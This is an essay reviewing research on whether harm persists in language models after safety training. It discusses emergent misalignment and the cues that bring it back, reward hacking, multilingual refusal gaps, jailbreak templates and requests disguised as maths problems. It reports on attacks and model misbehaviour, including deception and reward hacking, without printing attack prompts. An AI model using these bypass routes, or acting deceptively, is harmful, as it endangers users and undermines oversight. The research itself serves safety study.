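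Misalignment fell as HHH data increased, both with and without the cue. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate with the coding prompt was 0.41%, about ten times its rate without the prompt. The misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues give the rate without the prompt as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another, and a tenth of 0.41% would be 0.04%, but all of these rates are close to zero.

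The percentages reflect very few misaligned answers. Each condition has 2,400 answers (eight questions, with 100 answers per question from each of three seeds). If the rates cover all of them, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, and the rate without the cue is about one. A split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the cue made no difference, so the cue probably does matter in these models. But ten answers are weak evidence about which questions cause failures. The two questions that failed have an average rate of about 1.6%, and with another three seeds the failures might well occur on other questions.

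Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in a version with chat data from another source, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 HHH examples. These results make it more likely that some misalignment survives when the prompt contains the cue, but they don't show that the amount is large.

### Why a cue can control behaviour

A training method adjusts a model to fit its examples, and several different rules can fit the same examples. Suppose that a fraction f of the examples is harmful. The average error that training tries to reduce, known as the loss, is then

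loss = f × (error on harmful examples) + (1 − f) × (error on harmless examples)

If every example is harmful, f is 1 and the second term is zero. A model that behaves badly everywhere then fits the data as well as one that behaves badly only on code, and it doesn't have to detect whether a prompt is about code. Once harmless conversations are added, a model that behaves badly everywhere gets them wrong and a model that behaves well everywhere gets the insecure code wrong, so neither fits the data well. A rule such as "behave badly when the prompt looks like code" makes both terms small.

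This explains how a small amount of harmless data can remove harmful answers to ordinary questions but not to questions that contain the cue. It doesn't explain why the cue triggers so many kinds of misbehaviour. If a model had learned only to give poisonous fish recipes, we wouldn't expect it to give bad advice to a bored angler. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has two effects, a general shift towards misbehaviour and a set of tendencies tied to particular contexts. Harmless data counteracts the general shift, but when the cue is present, the model still shows the same wide range of misbehaviour as before, including extreme opinions and deception.

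Mai and Kaczér (2026) test this explanation directly in *ContextLift* by splitting each prompt into the situation the user describes and the request that follows. The training data mixes bad answers to prompts where both parts are medical with good answers to prompts where neither part is. A model can therefore tell the two kinds of example apart by the situation alone. If it does, harmless examples that pair a medical situation with a good answer should break the link between medical situations and bad answers.

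The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 5,400 examples of bad advice about security, law or medicine, plus 20% as many harmless examples. In one version, half of the harmless examples were copies of the other half, with the same good answers but with a sentence from a random prompt in the bad data attached. On questions with a cue, this cut misaligned answers from 18.9% to 2.6% for the security models, from 41.9% to 6.1% for the legal ones and from 58.2% to 12.8% for the medical ones. Copies without the extra sentence made no real difference.

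Sentences from everyday conversations unrelated to the bad data achieved about three quarters of the improvement over plain copies. The model had apparently learned largely to behave badly when any description of a situation came before the request, and only part of what it learned was specific to medicine or law.

Other work suggests that a cue need not be relevant to the trained behaviour. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports experiments in which every training example carried a fixed but irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus. In a few of these experiments, the model showed the trained behaviour less when the prompt was absent. In training on insecure code, one such prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment on the usual questions. The effect is unreliable, because irrelevant prompts made the trained behaviour spread more widely in another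 set-up, and each result comes from a single seed.

Inoculation prompting uses this kind of conditioning on purpose. Developers add a training prompt that permits or explains the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. Harmless system prompts asking for honesty or truth-seeking then brought misalignment back, but did not cause it in the original model. In a related experiment with ten seeds, even prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt could act as cues. A stronger test is to reuse the exact training prompt. After training on false trivia answers, this produced 21.6% misaligned answers when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own.

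A request for honesty has little obvious resemblance to a description of a malicious assistant, except that both are short statements about what the assistant is. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those of the training prompt. This closeness predicted a prompt's strength better than comparisons of the text did. Resemblance probably depends on how the model represents the prompt, which a person can't see by reading it.

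### Is the effect really uneven?

The cued prompts may have had higher rates before the correction. In Betley and colleagues' original experiment, the rates were 20% and 65%, so the odds of a misaligned answer were about seven times higher when the prompt evoked coding. After 10,000 HHH examples, they were about ten times higher. The coding prompts in the two experiments may not match, and the second figure is based on only about eleven answers in all. Still, the results are close to what we would expect if the correction had cut the odds by the same factor for both kinds of prompt. So although the repair experiment is often taken to show that harm survives in prompts that resemble earlier harmful training, it is weak evidence for that view.

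The conditional-rule explanation also doesn't easily account for how well the repair worked. A model that misbehaves only on coding prompts already gives good answers to HHH conversations, so training on HHH data should hardly change it. Yet this training cut the rate of misbehavior with the cue to 0.41% in a model previously trained only on insecure code, whereas a mix with 90% insecure code gave a rate of 25%. The correction must have spread well beyond the kind of prompt in the HHH data, much as we would expect if a shared mechanism were responsible.

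Mai and Kaczér tested the same kinds of question and cue with and without harmless data, so their results suit the comparison better. The last column of the table is calculated from their rates.

| Bad advice on | Cue in prompt | Misaligned, no harmless data | Misaligned, with harmless data | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | No | 36.0% | 1.9% | 29 |
| Security | Yes | 63.4% | 18.9% | 7.4 |
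| Law | No | 37.7% | 2.9% | 20 |
| Law | Yes | 69.5% | 41.9% | 3.2 |
| Medicine | No | 34.4% | 5.6% | 8.8 |
| Medicine | Yes | 75.3% | 58.2% | 2.2 |

In all three subjects, the harmless data cut the odds of misalignment about four to six times as much without the cue as with it. None of the starting rates is close to 100%, so starting difficulty can't explain this gap. The true gap is probably larger, because Mai and Kaczér left out incoherent answers, which made up about 40% of the cued answers from the models without harmless data. Leaving them out inflated the starting rates with the cue. The result comes from one small model and one judge, and the questions without a cue included some variants that the cued set lacked.

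Harm persisted most in this experiment on direct requests for the kind of advice that the models had learned to get wrong. The share of misaligned answers to these requests was 91% to 98% without harmless data and 94% to 99% with it. Mai and Kaczér treat these answers as the task that the fine-tuning is meant to teach, so they count it as a success that their method leaves them unchanged. But for someone who asks such a model about a medicine, these answers are the worst failures, and they occur without any subtle cue in the prompt.

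### From planted harm to ordinary training

Mai and Kaczér, like Dubiński and colleagues, mixed in harmless examples while the model was learning the bad behaviour, so their experiments don't test whether later training can repair a harmful model. When repair comes afterwards, the harmful behaviour that remains ranges from very little after HHH training to the large amount that MacDiarmid and colleagues found on agentic tests. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports results closer to the low end. Its models were more misaligned on tasks that resembled their bad training data. For example, models trained on bad tutoring did worse on tutoring prompts than models trained on bad critiques did. But further training on good examples brought emergent misalignment close to zero in most combinations of the task that had caused it and the task that supplied the good examples.

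Differences in answer length can also make a repair look more effective than it is. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the repair seemed to last through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the repaired model misaligned again. Because length distinguished the safe examples from the risky ones, it could have acted as a cue, as a coding template can, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

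The bad behaviour in most of these studies is also artificial, produced by training that no developer would set out to do, such as on thousands of poisonous fish recipes. Reward hacking is the closest to an ordinary accident, since it can arise whenever a task has a flawed grader, and more bad behaviour remained in that case than in any other after a separate round of safety training. That makes MacDiarmid and colleagues' result the most important one for real systems, though a single figure of "up to 70%" gives little idea of the typical case.

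How much a cue matters in use depends on how often it appears. If one prompt in a thousand asked for a Python string, GPT-4o's failures on those prompts at the 20% mix would add only about 0.02 percentage points to its average failure rate, too little for ordinary monitoring of averages to detect. If a company built a product around the same template, every request would contain the cue, and more than a fifth of the answers to questions like the eight in the test could be misaligned. The model's developer could test for the problem with cues from the bad data, but only after learning that the bad data was there.

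## The case that harm survives in certain topics, wordings and languages

A model may refuse unevenly even if nobody has trained it to misbehave, because its safety data covers far fewer situations than its pretraining data. Alexander Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model can therefore understand a request well enough to help with it without having learned to refuse it. They called this mismatched generalisation and used it to explain why some jailbreaks worked on the chat models of the time.

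If this view is right, harmful answers should be most common where the model is competent but was trained on little safety data. These may not be the languages it knows least, because a model that barely writes Zulu can't give much harmful help in Zulu. Adding safety data in a neglected language should also reduce harm in that language more than adding data in other languages does. A shared refusal mechanism would narrow that difference, because safety data in one language would also reduce harm in others.

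### Language gaps in recent models

*How I Aligned Your Model* measured these gaps with 200 requests from HarmBench. The researchers replaced the words that make each request harmful with a slot, translated the resulting template into 59 languages, and filled the slot in several ways. A judge model then counted the answers that gave unsafe help.

Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the English prompts and 13.7% of the translated ones, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But Llama 3.3 70B did worse in English, with 8.0% harmful answers compared with 5.3% on the translated prompts. Qwen3.5 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stayed below 0.5% on both sets. gpt-oss-20b also refused 32% of harmless requests built from the same templates, but Qwen refused only 3.5% of them. So a model can avoid a large language gap without refusing many harmless requests, at least on these prompts.

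Outside English, Llama's rate varied widely by language, from 0.4% in Dutch and 0.5% in Spanish to 14.5% in Japanese and 16.0% in Yoruba. The web contains a lot of Japanese text, so Llama probably handles the language well. Limited safety data is therefore a more plausible explanation for the Japanese rate than poor language ability.

Smaller gaps are less certain because they can depend on which judge grades the answers. For Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, the main judge found 4.1 percentage points more harm in other languages than in English, while another judge, grading a sample of the answers, found 1.6 points less.

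### More safety training, in 44 languages

The same researchers then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The models' developers had already trained them for safety, so the table shows the effect of additional safety training. It lists the share of harmful answers before and after that additional training for six of the 59 test languages.

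| Language | In the added safety data | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Yes | 16.6% → 1.1% | 38.6% → 2.8% | 30.7% → 2.1% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Catalan | No | 16.6% → 1.0% | 17.7% → 1.8% | 12.3% → 1.1% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
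| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

Most of the benefit carried over to languages missing from the added safety data. In Llama, the average harm rate fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the languages the data covered and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the 16 others. A shared mechanism would produce this result, which suggests that refusal doesn't have to be taught one language at a time.

After training, Apertus gave harmful answers 1.1% of the time in the languages it had trained on and 2.3% of the time in the others. Most of that gap comes from Hausa and Zulu, since the other 14 untrained languages average only 1.4%. Training cut the odds of a harmful answer about thirtyfold in Yoruba, which was in the data, but only 1.3-fold in Zulu, which was not. Starting difficulty can't explain a difference this large. But Apertus also went from refusing none of the harmless Yoruba requests to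 refusing 27% of them, so part of its improvement in Yoruba probably comes from refusing more requests of any kind.

Olmo's Amharic result is the hardest to explain by missing data, because harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though Amharic was in the training set. Before the training, Olmo may have written too little usable Amharic to do harm, and the training may have improved its Amharic faster than it taught refusal. The rise may also be an accident of one training run, because the DPO step used a single seed.

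Safety training transferred less completely in two studies that used narrower training data. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), refusal training in English alone does not make a model safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm, and the benefit transfers more easily between related languages such as Polish and Czech. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after safety training in high-resource languages (those with plenty of text to learn from), 1.2% of Gemma 2 9B's answers were harmful on one multilingual test. For Qwen3 8B, the figure was 5.9% on the same test and 23.4% on another. How far safety training carries from one language to another seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

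### Harmless fine-tuning in nine languages

Another way to look for unevenness is to weaken a model's safety and see where it fails first. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this with harmless data in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 ordinary questions and answers in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small chat models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time, with three seeds per language.

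Every model received the SORRY-Bench requests in both English and the language of its fine-tuning. Native speakers corrected the translated requests, and a translation model turned the answers into English for the judge. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with harmful requests before and after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Fine-tuned in | Requests in English | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
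|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The largest relative rise was in the bigger Gemma model, which has 4 billion parameters. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Fine-tuning it in English hardly changed its answers to English requests, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it refuse more English requests. A developer who adapted this model for Portuguese speakers but tested it only in English could easily have concluded that it was as safe as before.

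These results concern uneven loss of safety, and the original safety training might still have worked evenly. But they are evidence against the idea that a model has a single level of caution that fine-tuning raises or lowers in all languages together. After fine-tuning in Hindi, Llama 3.2 1B complied more often in English and less often in Hindi, and measuring compliance on a different scale would not make these opposite changes even. With a gentler training setting, its Hindi compliance rate rose slightly, to 25.3%, so the direction of the change also depends on how strong the fine-tuning is.

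Some of the other differences depend partly on how the increase is measured. In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose by a larger factor in the fine-tuning language than it did in the experiment with English data and English requests. But rates outside English usually started lower, which leaves more room for a large ratio. When Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on Portuguese, its compliance rate rose 2.4-fold in English and 3.4-fold in Portuguese, while the odds of compliance rose 5.9-fold and 7.1-fold, a much smaller relative gap.

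The rarest languages did not lose the most safety either. In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance with harmful requests in the fine-tuning language rose more for languages with more text online. The larger models showed no clear pattern. Irish is a poor test because 17% of a sample of its training data was mistranslated, compared with 1% or 2% for the other languages. Qwen3 0.6B also answered fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning, so its apparent gain in safety is probably damage to the model.

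### The same request in another form

A model that is fluent in a language can still respond differently to two versions of the same request. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewrote 313 harmful requests as mathematics problems and gave them to gpt-oss-20b. The released model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the rewritten requests (about 25) and to none of the plain ones. No one had deliberately introduced this weakness, so it is a fair example of harmful behavior that remains in an unusual format.

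The researchers then trained the model to follow a constitution, a written list of rules for its character. They used synthetic documents about the rules, supervised examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked whether answers followed the rules. Afterwards, no version of the model gave harmful answers to more than 1.4% of the rewritten requests. One rule in the constitution was that a harmful request stays harmful however someone phrases it, so the training addressed this gap directly. It isn't clear that safety training without such a rule would have closed it.

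In a later stage, Khursheed and colleagues deliberately reopened the gap by rewarding the model for answering harmful requests in mathematical form and penalising it for answering the plain versions. After 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form rose to 82% in gpt-oss-20b and 60% in the models with character training. The latter reached about the same level as gpt-oss-20b by step 120. Refusals of plain requests hardly changed. These figures are averages over repeat trainings from two starting points, but each version of the constitution went through character training only once.

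The reward favoured exactly this split, so the rise is planted harm rather than harm that safety training failed to remove. It does show that refusal of plain requests can stay intact while refusal of the same requests in another form collapses. The harmful behaviour also spread somewhat to requests rewritten as code, but barely to those rewritten as stories. By the end, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came with reasoning that the rules did not apply, so most of these answers did not come from overlooking the rules.

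Ordinary rewording has smaller and less consistent effects. In one comparison of seven leading models in *How I Aligned Your Model*, paraphrasing elaborate requests that were already disguised made every model fail more often, by up to 3.7 percentage points. It had no such effect on short, direct requests. Wrapping harmful requests in known jailbreak formats raised the failure rate of Apertus 1.5 8B from 1.8% to 24.6%, while that of Qwen3.5 27B stayed below 0.1%.

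The DPO step of Olmo 3.1 32B is still the clearest case of one training step making a model safer on direct requests but less safe on disguised ones. Wording probably matters most when it makes a request look like another task the model has learned to complete.

### Topics and unclear rules

Differences between topics are harder to interpret, since a fraud request and a weapons request usually differ in wording as well. Hawkins and colleagues combined all the topics in SORRY-Bench into one rate for each model and language. Templates allow a cleaner comparison because they keep the wording fixed and change only what the request names. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, requests naming local groups, places or events got harmful answers about as often as requests with generic names in the same slots. But of the requests that got a harmful answer with at least one kind of name, fewer than half got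 one with both.

Templates that failed with some names and not with others also produced between 60% and 100% of all unsafe answers. Trying only one name per template missed roughly half of the templates that could fail. Safety training may leave weaknesses tied to particular names. However, each model gave only its single most likely answer to each prompt, and when a model is close to undecided, almost any small change may alter that answer. Changing the name could then act much like drawing another random answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to sample many answers for each name and check whether the same names keep failing.

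A high rate of harmful answers on a topic can also reflect disagreement about what the model should refuse. Experts in AI safety and content moderation reviewed a sample of the template prompts in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful to them. The researchers left out HarmBench's copyright requests because the prompt alone doesn't settle whether answering is harmful, which makes such requests a poor test for failures of training. Unclear rules explain harmful answers much less well when nearly everyone agrees that the request is harmful, as with most of the harmful prompts in this sample.

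### Language or comprehension?

The same kind of doubt applies to comparisons between languages. A model with a poor grasp of Yoruba might fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and still write nothing useful. The first problem raises the harm rate and the second lowers it, so the rate alone can't distinguish a gap in safety from a gap in ability.

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 30.7% of Korean prompts and 20.4% of Yoruba ones. Wang and colleagues had found compliance rates of 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but that would not obviously cut the Yoruba figure by three quarters while leaving the Korean one almost unchanged. A likely explanation is that many of the model's Yoruba answers neither refuse the request nor help with it.

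Olmo 3 7B fits this explanation too. Before the extra safety training, its harm rate was 4.1% in Welsh, 5.4% in Armenian and 6.3% in Georgian, but 35.0% in Slovak and 38.6% in Korean. The rate was also low in the languages with the most training text, such as French at 8.5%. Harm was highest in languages with a moderate amount of text, which a model knows well enough to be useful but where its safety training carries over poorly. Fine-tuning that improves a model's Welsh could therefore raise its harm rate in Welsh without weakening any safeguard.

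*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* recommends checking whether a model replies in the language of the prompt, because the share of harmful answers alone is not enough. It is also useful to check how the model handles harmless requests in the same language. Before the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 1.0% of harmless Korean requests and gave harmful answers to 30.7% of harmful ones, compared with about 10% of harmful requests in English. The judge counted only answers that gave unsafe help, so poor Korean is unlikely to explain the higher rate. After training, the harmful rate in Korean was 2.1% and refusals of harmless requests had risen to 5.9%, so safety data could close most of the gap.

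## The case that harm depends on the individual training run

Most of the evidence on the languages and formats where safety training is weak comes from one finished model per training recipe. If a developer ran the same recipe again, the new model might fail on the same prompts or on different ones. If it failed on different ones, a list of the first model's weaknesses would be a poor guide to the second's.

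Testing whether harm depends on the individual training run requires several models that differ only in that run. Chang et al. compared whole pretraining runs, which to their knowledge nobody had done before with models trained to refuse. Fraser et al. and Dubiński et al. repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute.

### 150 models from 25 datasets

Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a collection from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained a one-billion-parameter model three times on each of 25 datasets, using 100 billion tokens per run. The three runs on a dataset differ only in the pretraining seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

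Each of the 75 base models then went through the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, including safety data that covers jailbreaks, followed by DPO on about 378,000 pairs of answers. Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times at temperature 1, producing more than nine million answers.

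A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals. Its vulnerability profile is the list of these rates for every prompt. To compare two profiles, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if they are unrelated.

### Correcting for sampling noise

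Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If a model's true non-refusal rate on a prompt is 50%, a sample of 20 answers will usually contain anywhere from 6 to 14 non-refusals. Two identical models would therefore get somewhat different profiles, and their correlation would fall short of 1. Chang and colleagues removed this effect with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

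corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two measured profiles, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' profiles. A reliability shows how well a profile would agree with a second profile measured on the same model. To estimate it, Chang and colleagues split each model's 20 answers into two sets of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. Ten answers are noisier than 20, so they adjusted this half-to-half correlation, h, upwards:

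ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

In twelve models pretrained on the main dataset, the reliabilities were about 0.945. Models that shared a pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, which rises to 0.984 when divided by 0.945 to correct for reliability. Models from different runs had a measured correlation of 0.767, or 0.811 after the same correction.

A later check suggests that the correction works. Chang and colleagues post-trained the same base models again with the same seeds, changing only how they split the work across GPUs. Each new model had a measured correlation of about 0.945 with its earlier copy, which rose to 0.9999 after correction. The correction accounts only for random variation in the answers a model gave, not for mistakes by the judge.

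### Which prompts fail

Averaged over the 25 datasets, the corrected correlation between two models' profiles was 0.984 when they were built on the same base model, 0.811 when they came from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed as well. The order was the same in every dataset. A new pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation about five times as much as a change of data did.

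Chang and colleagues also followed individual prompts from one model to another. The table uses their main measures.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Second model's non-refusal rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first | Prompts failing at least 90% of the time in the first model that also do so in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
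| Data only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

These figures only partly support the idea that harm depends on the training run. The prompts that worked best against one model had a non-refusal rate only about 7% lower against a model from another run, so prompts collected from one model would still be useful for testing the next.

The correlations lead to the same conclusion. If each profile is the sum of independent effects from the prompts, the data, the pretraining run and the post-training seed, and all profiles have the same variance, then the correlation between two models is the share of variance they have in common. Under these assumptions, about 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all 150 models. The data accounts for another 3%, the pretraining run for 17% and the post-training seed for 2%. The pretraining run therefore matters far more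 than the data, but much less than the prompts themselves.

Much of the common part is unsurprising, because any model tends to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues removed some of it using 1,212 HarmBench prompts, each of which places one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 jailbreak templates. For each model, they estimated how effective each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both to isolate the model's response to particular combinations. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between these isolated responses by 0.525, compared with 0.210 before the subtraction. The details of a profile therefore depend on the run much more than its broad outline does.

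Which attack is most dangerous can depend on the pretraining run. The most successful template on one model was also the most successful on another model from the same run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Some of these changes occurred between templates that were nearly tied, since each template's success rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts. But larger leads also reversed. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run.

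Profiles are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar profile among the 75 models with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same run every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the search still found the right run 98% of the time on average. A similar search for the dataset used to train a model from an unseen run succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases. Chance would give two, so the dataset also affects the profile.

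### How often a model fails

The data clearly matters more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. It had the largest estimated share of the variance in a model's average non-refusal rate, at 49%. But it may not matter most, because the pretraining run's share could be anywhere from 16% to 59% and the post-training seed's from 11% to 37%.

These findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. If one model's rate is ten points higher than another's on every prompt, their profiles correlate perfectly. Changing the data may raise or lower the rate on many prompts together and leave the ranking of the prompts almost unchanged.

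The post-training seed can have the same effect. In a preliminary experiment, Chang and colleagues ran the DPO step three times on a single fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, changing only the seed. The three models refused 52.9%, 46.6% and 48.1% of the prompts in the WildJailbreak test set, yet the corrected correlations between their profiles on harmful prompts were 0.981 to 0.989. A developer who saw only the correlations might think that the seed made no difference and miss the gap of about six percentage points between the highest and lowest refusal rates.

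Random differences of this size can reverse the ranking of two datasets. When Chang and colleagues picked one model from each of two datasets, the model with the lower rate came from the dataset with the higher average 23.4% of the time. By the judge's labels, a single model's rate estimates its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, and the averages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points across datasets. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

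### The same seed does not give the same model

If the pretraining seed determined a model's weaknesses, a developer could reproduce them by reusing the seed. To test this, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the DataDecide runs twice with its original seed. Tiny arithmetic differences made the repeated runs diverge, starting at the first training step. By step 2,500 of 69,369, their weights were about 85% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

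After post-training, models from separate pretraining runs with the same seed had an average corrected correlation of 0.844. On the same dataset, the correlation was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Using the same seed therefore produced only about 18% of the increase in correlation that came from sharing a run.

Chang and colleagues also trained one model with the initial weights of one run and the data order of another, and a second model with the reverse combination. Pairs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. So there is no sign that the initial weights or the data order alone determines a model's weaknesses. But the comparison involves only four base models and could miss a small effect.

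The repeated runs averaged 58.1% and 57.8% on ten general benchmarks, close to the 57.9% for the three released runs on that dataset. A developer who checked only general ability would have no reason to expect the models to fail on different jailbreaks. Saving the seed is also no substitute for saving the weights, because a new run with the same seed differs from the original almost as much as a run with a new seed does.

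### A shared mechanism with different inputs

Differences between runs don't rule out a general refusal mechanism, because each run could develop one and still differ from the others in which prompts activate it. Chang and colleagues looked inside the twelve models pretrained on the main dataset, using Arditi and colleagues' method for finding a refusal direction.

The refusal directions of two models with the same base model were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. For models from different pretraining runs, the average was −0.021, which is nearly perpendicular. We'd expect this even if the mechanisms work alike, because separately trained networks can represent the same thing along different directions. Chang and colleagues therefore found a rotation that aligned one model's activations with another's on the same text. They applied this rotation to the first model's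 refusal direction and removed the result from the second model. On average, this raised non-refusal of plain harmful requests about 90% as much as removing the second model's own direction did. Removing the first model's direction without rotating it had almost no effect.

The strength of the refusal signal also helps explain why two runs fail on different prompts. For models pretrained on the other 24 datasets, Chang and colleagues took pairs from different runs and measured how far each prompt moved each model along its refusal direction. They measured this at one point late in the model, chosen from earlier results on the main dataset. The model with the stronger signal on a prompt tended to refuse that prompt more often. After correction for noise, the correlation between the difference in signal and the difference in refusal rate was about 0.58 in absolute value. A large part of the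 disagreement between runs therefore seems to involve the refusal signal, and perhaps safety training gives every run a similar mechanism but connects it to somewhat different prompts.

### How far the refusal results can be trusted

The judge, WildGuard, misses many refusals on jailbreak prompts. Two models that share a base model often write nearly identical answers, so WildGuard may make the same mistake on both, which would make their profiles look more similar than they are.

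To check whether the automated judge, WildGuard, had created this effect, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a pretraining run than for models that did not. By WildGuard's labels, the difference on the same answers was 0.203. Neither figure is corrected for noise, and the interval around the researchers' figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard probably didn't create the effect, but it may have inflated it.

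The effect doesn't seem to depend on one collection of safety data. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the supervised step with the same number from other public sources, then repeated post-training on the three base models from the main dataset. Sharing a pretraining run raised the corrected correlation by 0.178 with the new safety data and 0.175 with the old. However, the DPO data stayed the same, and all the models came from the DataDecide family.

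The small size of the models tested is a bigger limitation. The increase in correlation from sharing a run was 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These figures are not a reliable basis for predicting the effect in commercial models, which are much larger. Testing larger models directly would take a lot of computing time. Pretraining one of the billion-parameter models took about 745 processor-hours, and post-training it took about 30.

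The experiment also has no rates from before safety training, so it can't show whether training affected the runs differently. One base model may already have been more likely to help with certain requests, and post-training may then have cut the odds of non-refusal by the same factor in both runs. Measuring the base models wouldn't easily answer the question, because they almost never refuse.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* avoids part of this problem by measuring refusal after supervised fine-tuning and again after a further training step. It compares branches of a single pretraining run that differed only in their last 500 million tokens, which were, for example, web text, mathematics or safety material. According to Chang and colleagues, the branches refused similarly after the supervised step and diverged only later in post-training. Two models that look the same can therefore respond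 differently to later training because of their histories. But these branches were trained on different text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness in a training run.

### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Most developers who adapt a model start from a base or chat model that someone else trained, so the relevant randomness for them is in the fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues tested how much this randomness changes safety by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of about 14,600 ordinary instructions. They used five seeds for each pairing of model and data and tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench after each of five passes through the data.

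The widest range, 0.73 to 0.82, was in the Llama model after four passes through one of the datasets. Sampling at temperature 0.7 contributed to this range but probably can't account for all of it. If each of the 440 answers had the same 77.5% chance of being harmful, five scores would typically span about five percentage points by luck alone. The noise should be smaller than that, because the prompts were the same each time and many would get the same verdict however often they were sampled.

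The nine-point range is also the largest of 20 at that temperature (four pairings of model and data, each tested after each of five passes), so it overstates the usual effect of the seed. Fine-tuning raised the harm score well above the starting model's in every pairing, so the seed affected only how much safety the models lost.

Smaller effects are less certain. In the Llama models, the average harm score was higher at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped a lot. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher who had trained only one model might have reached the opposite conclusion.

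They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, through OpenAI's service. On average, the five resulting models were safer than the original, perhaps because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Their scores still varied widely between seeds, even at temperature 0. Better safeguards may therefore lower the average harm without making each run's result predictable.

### Ten seeds of inoculation prompting

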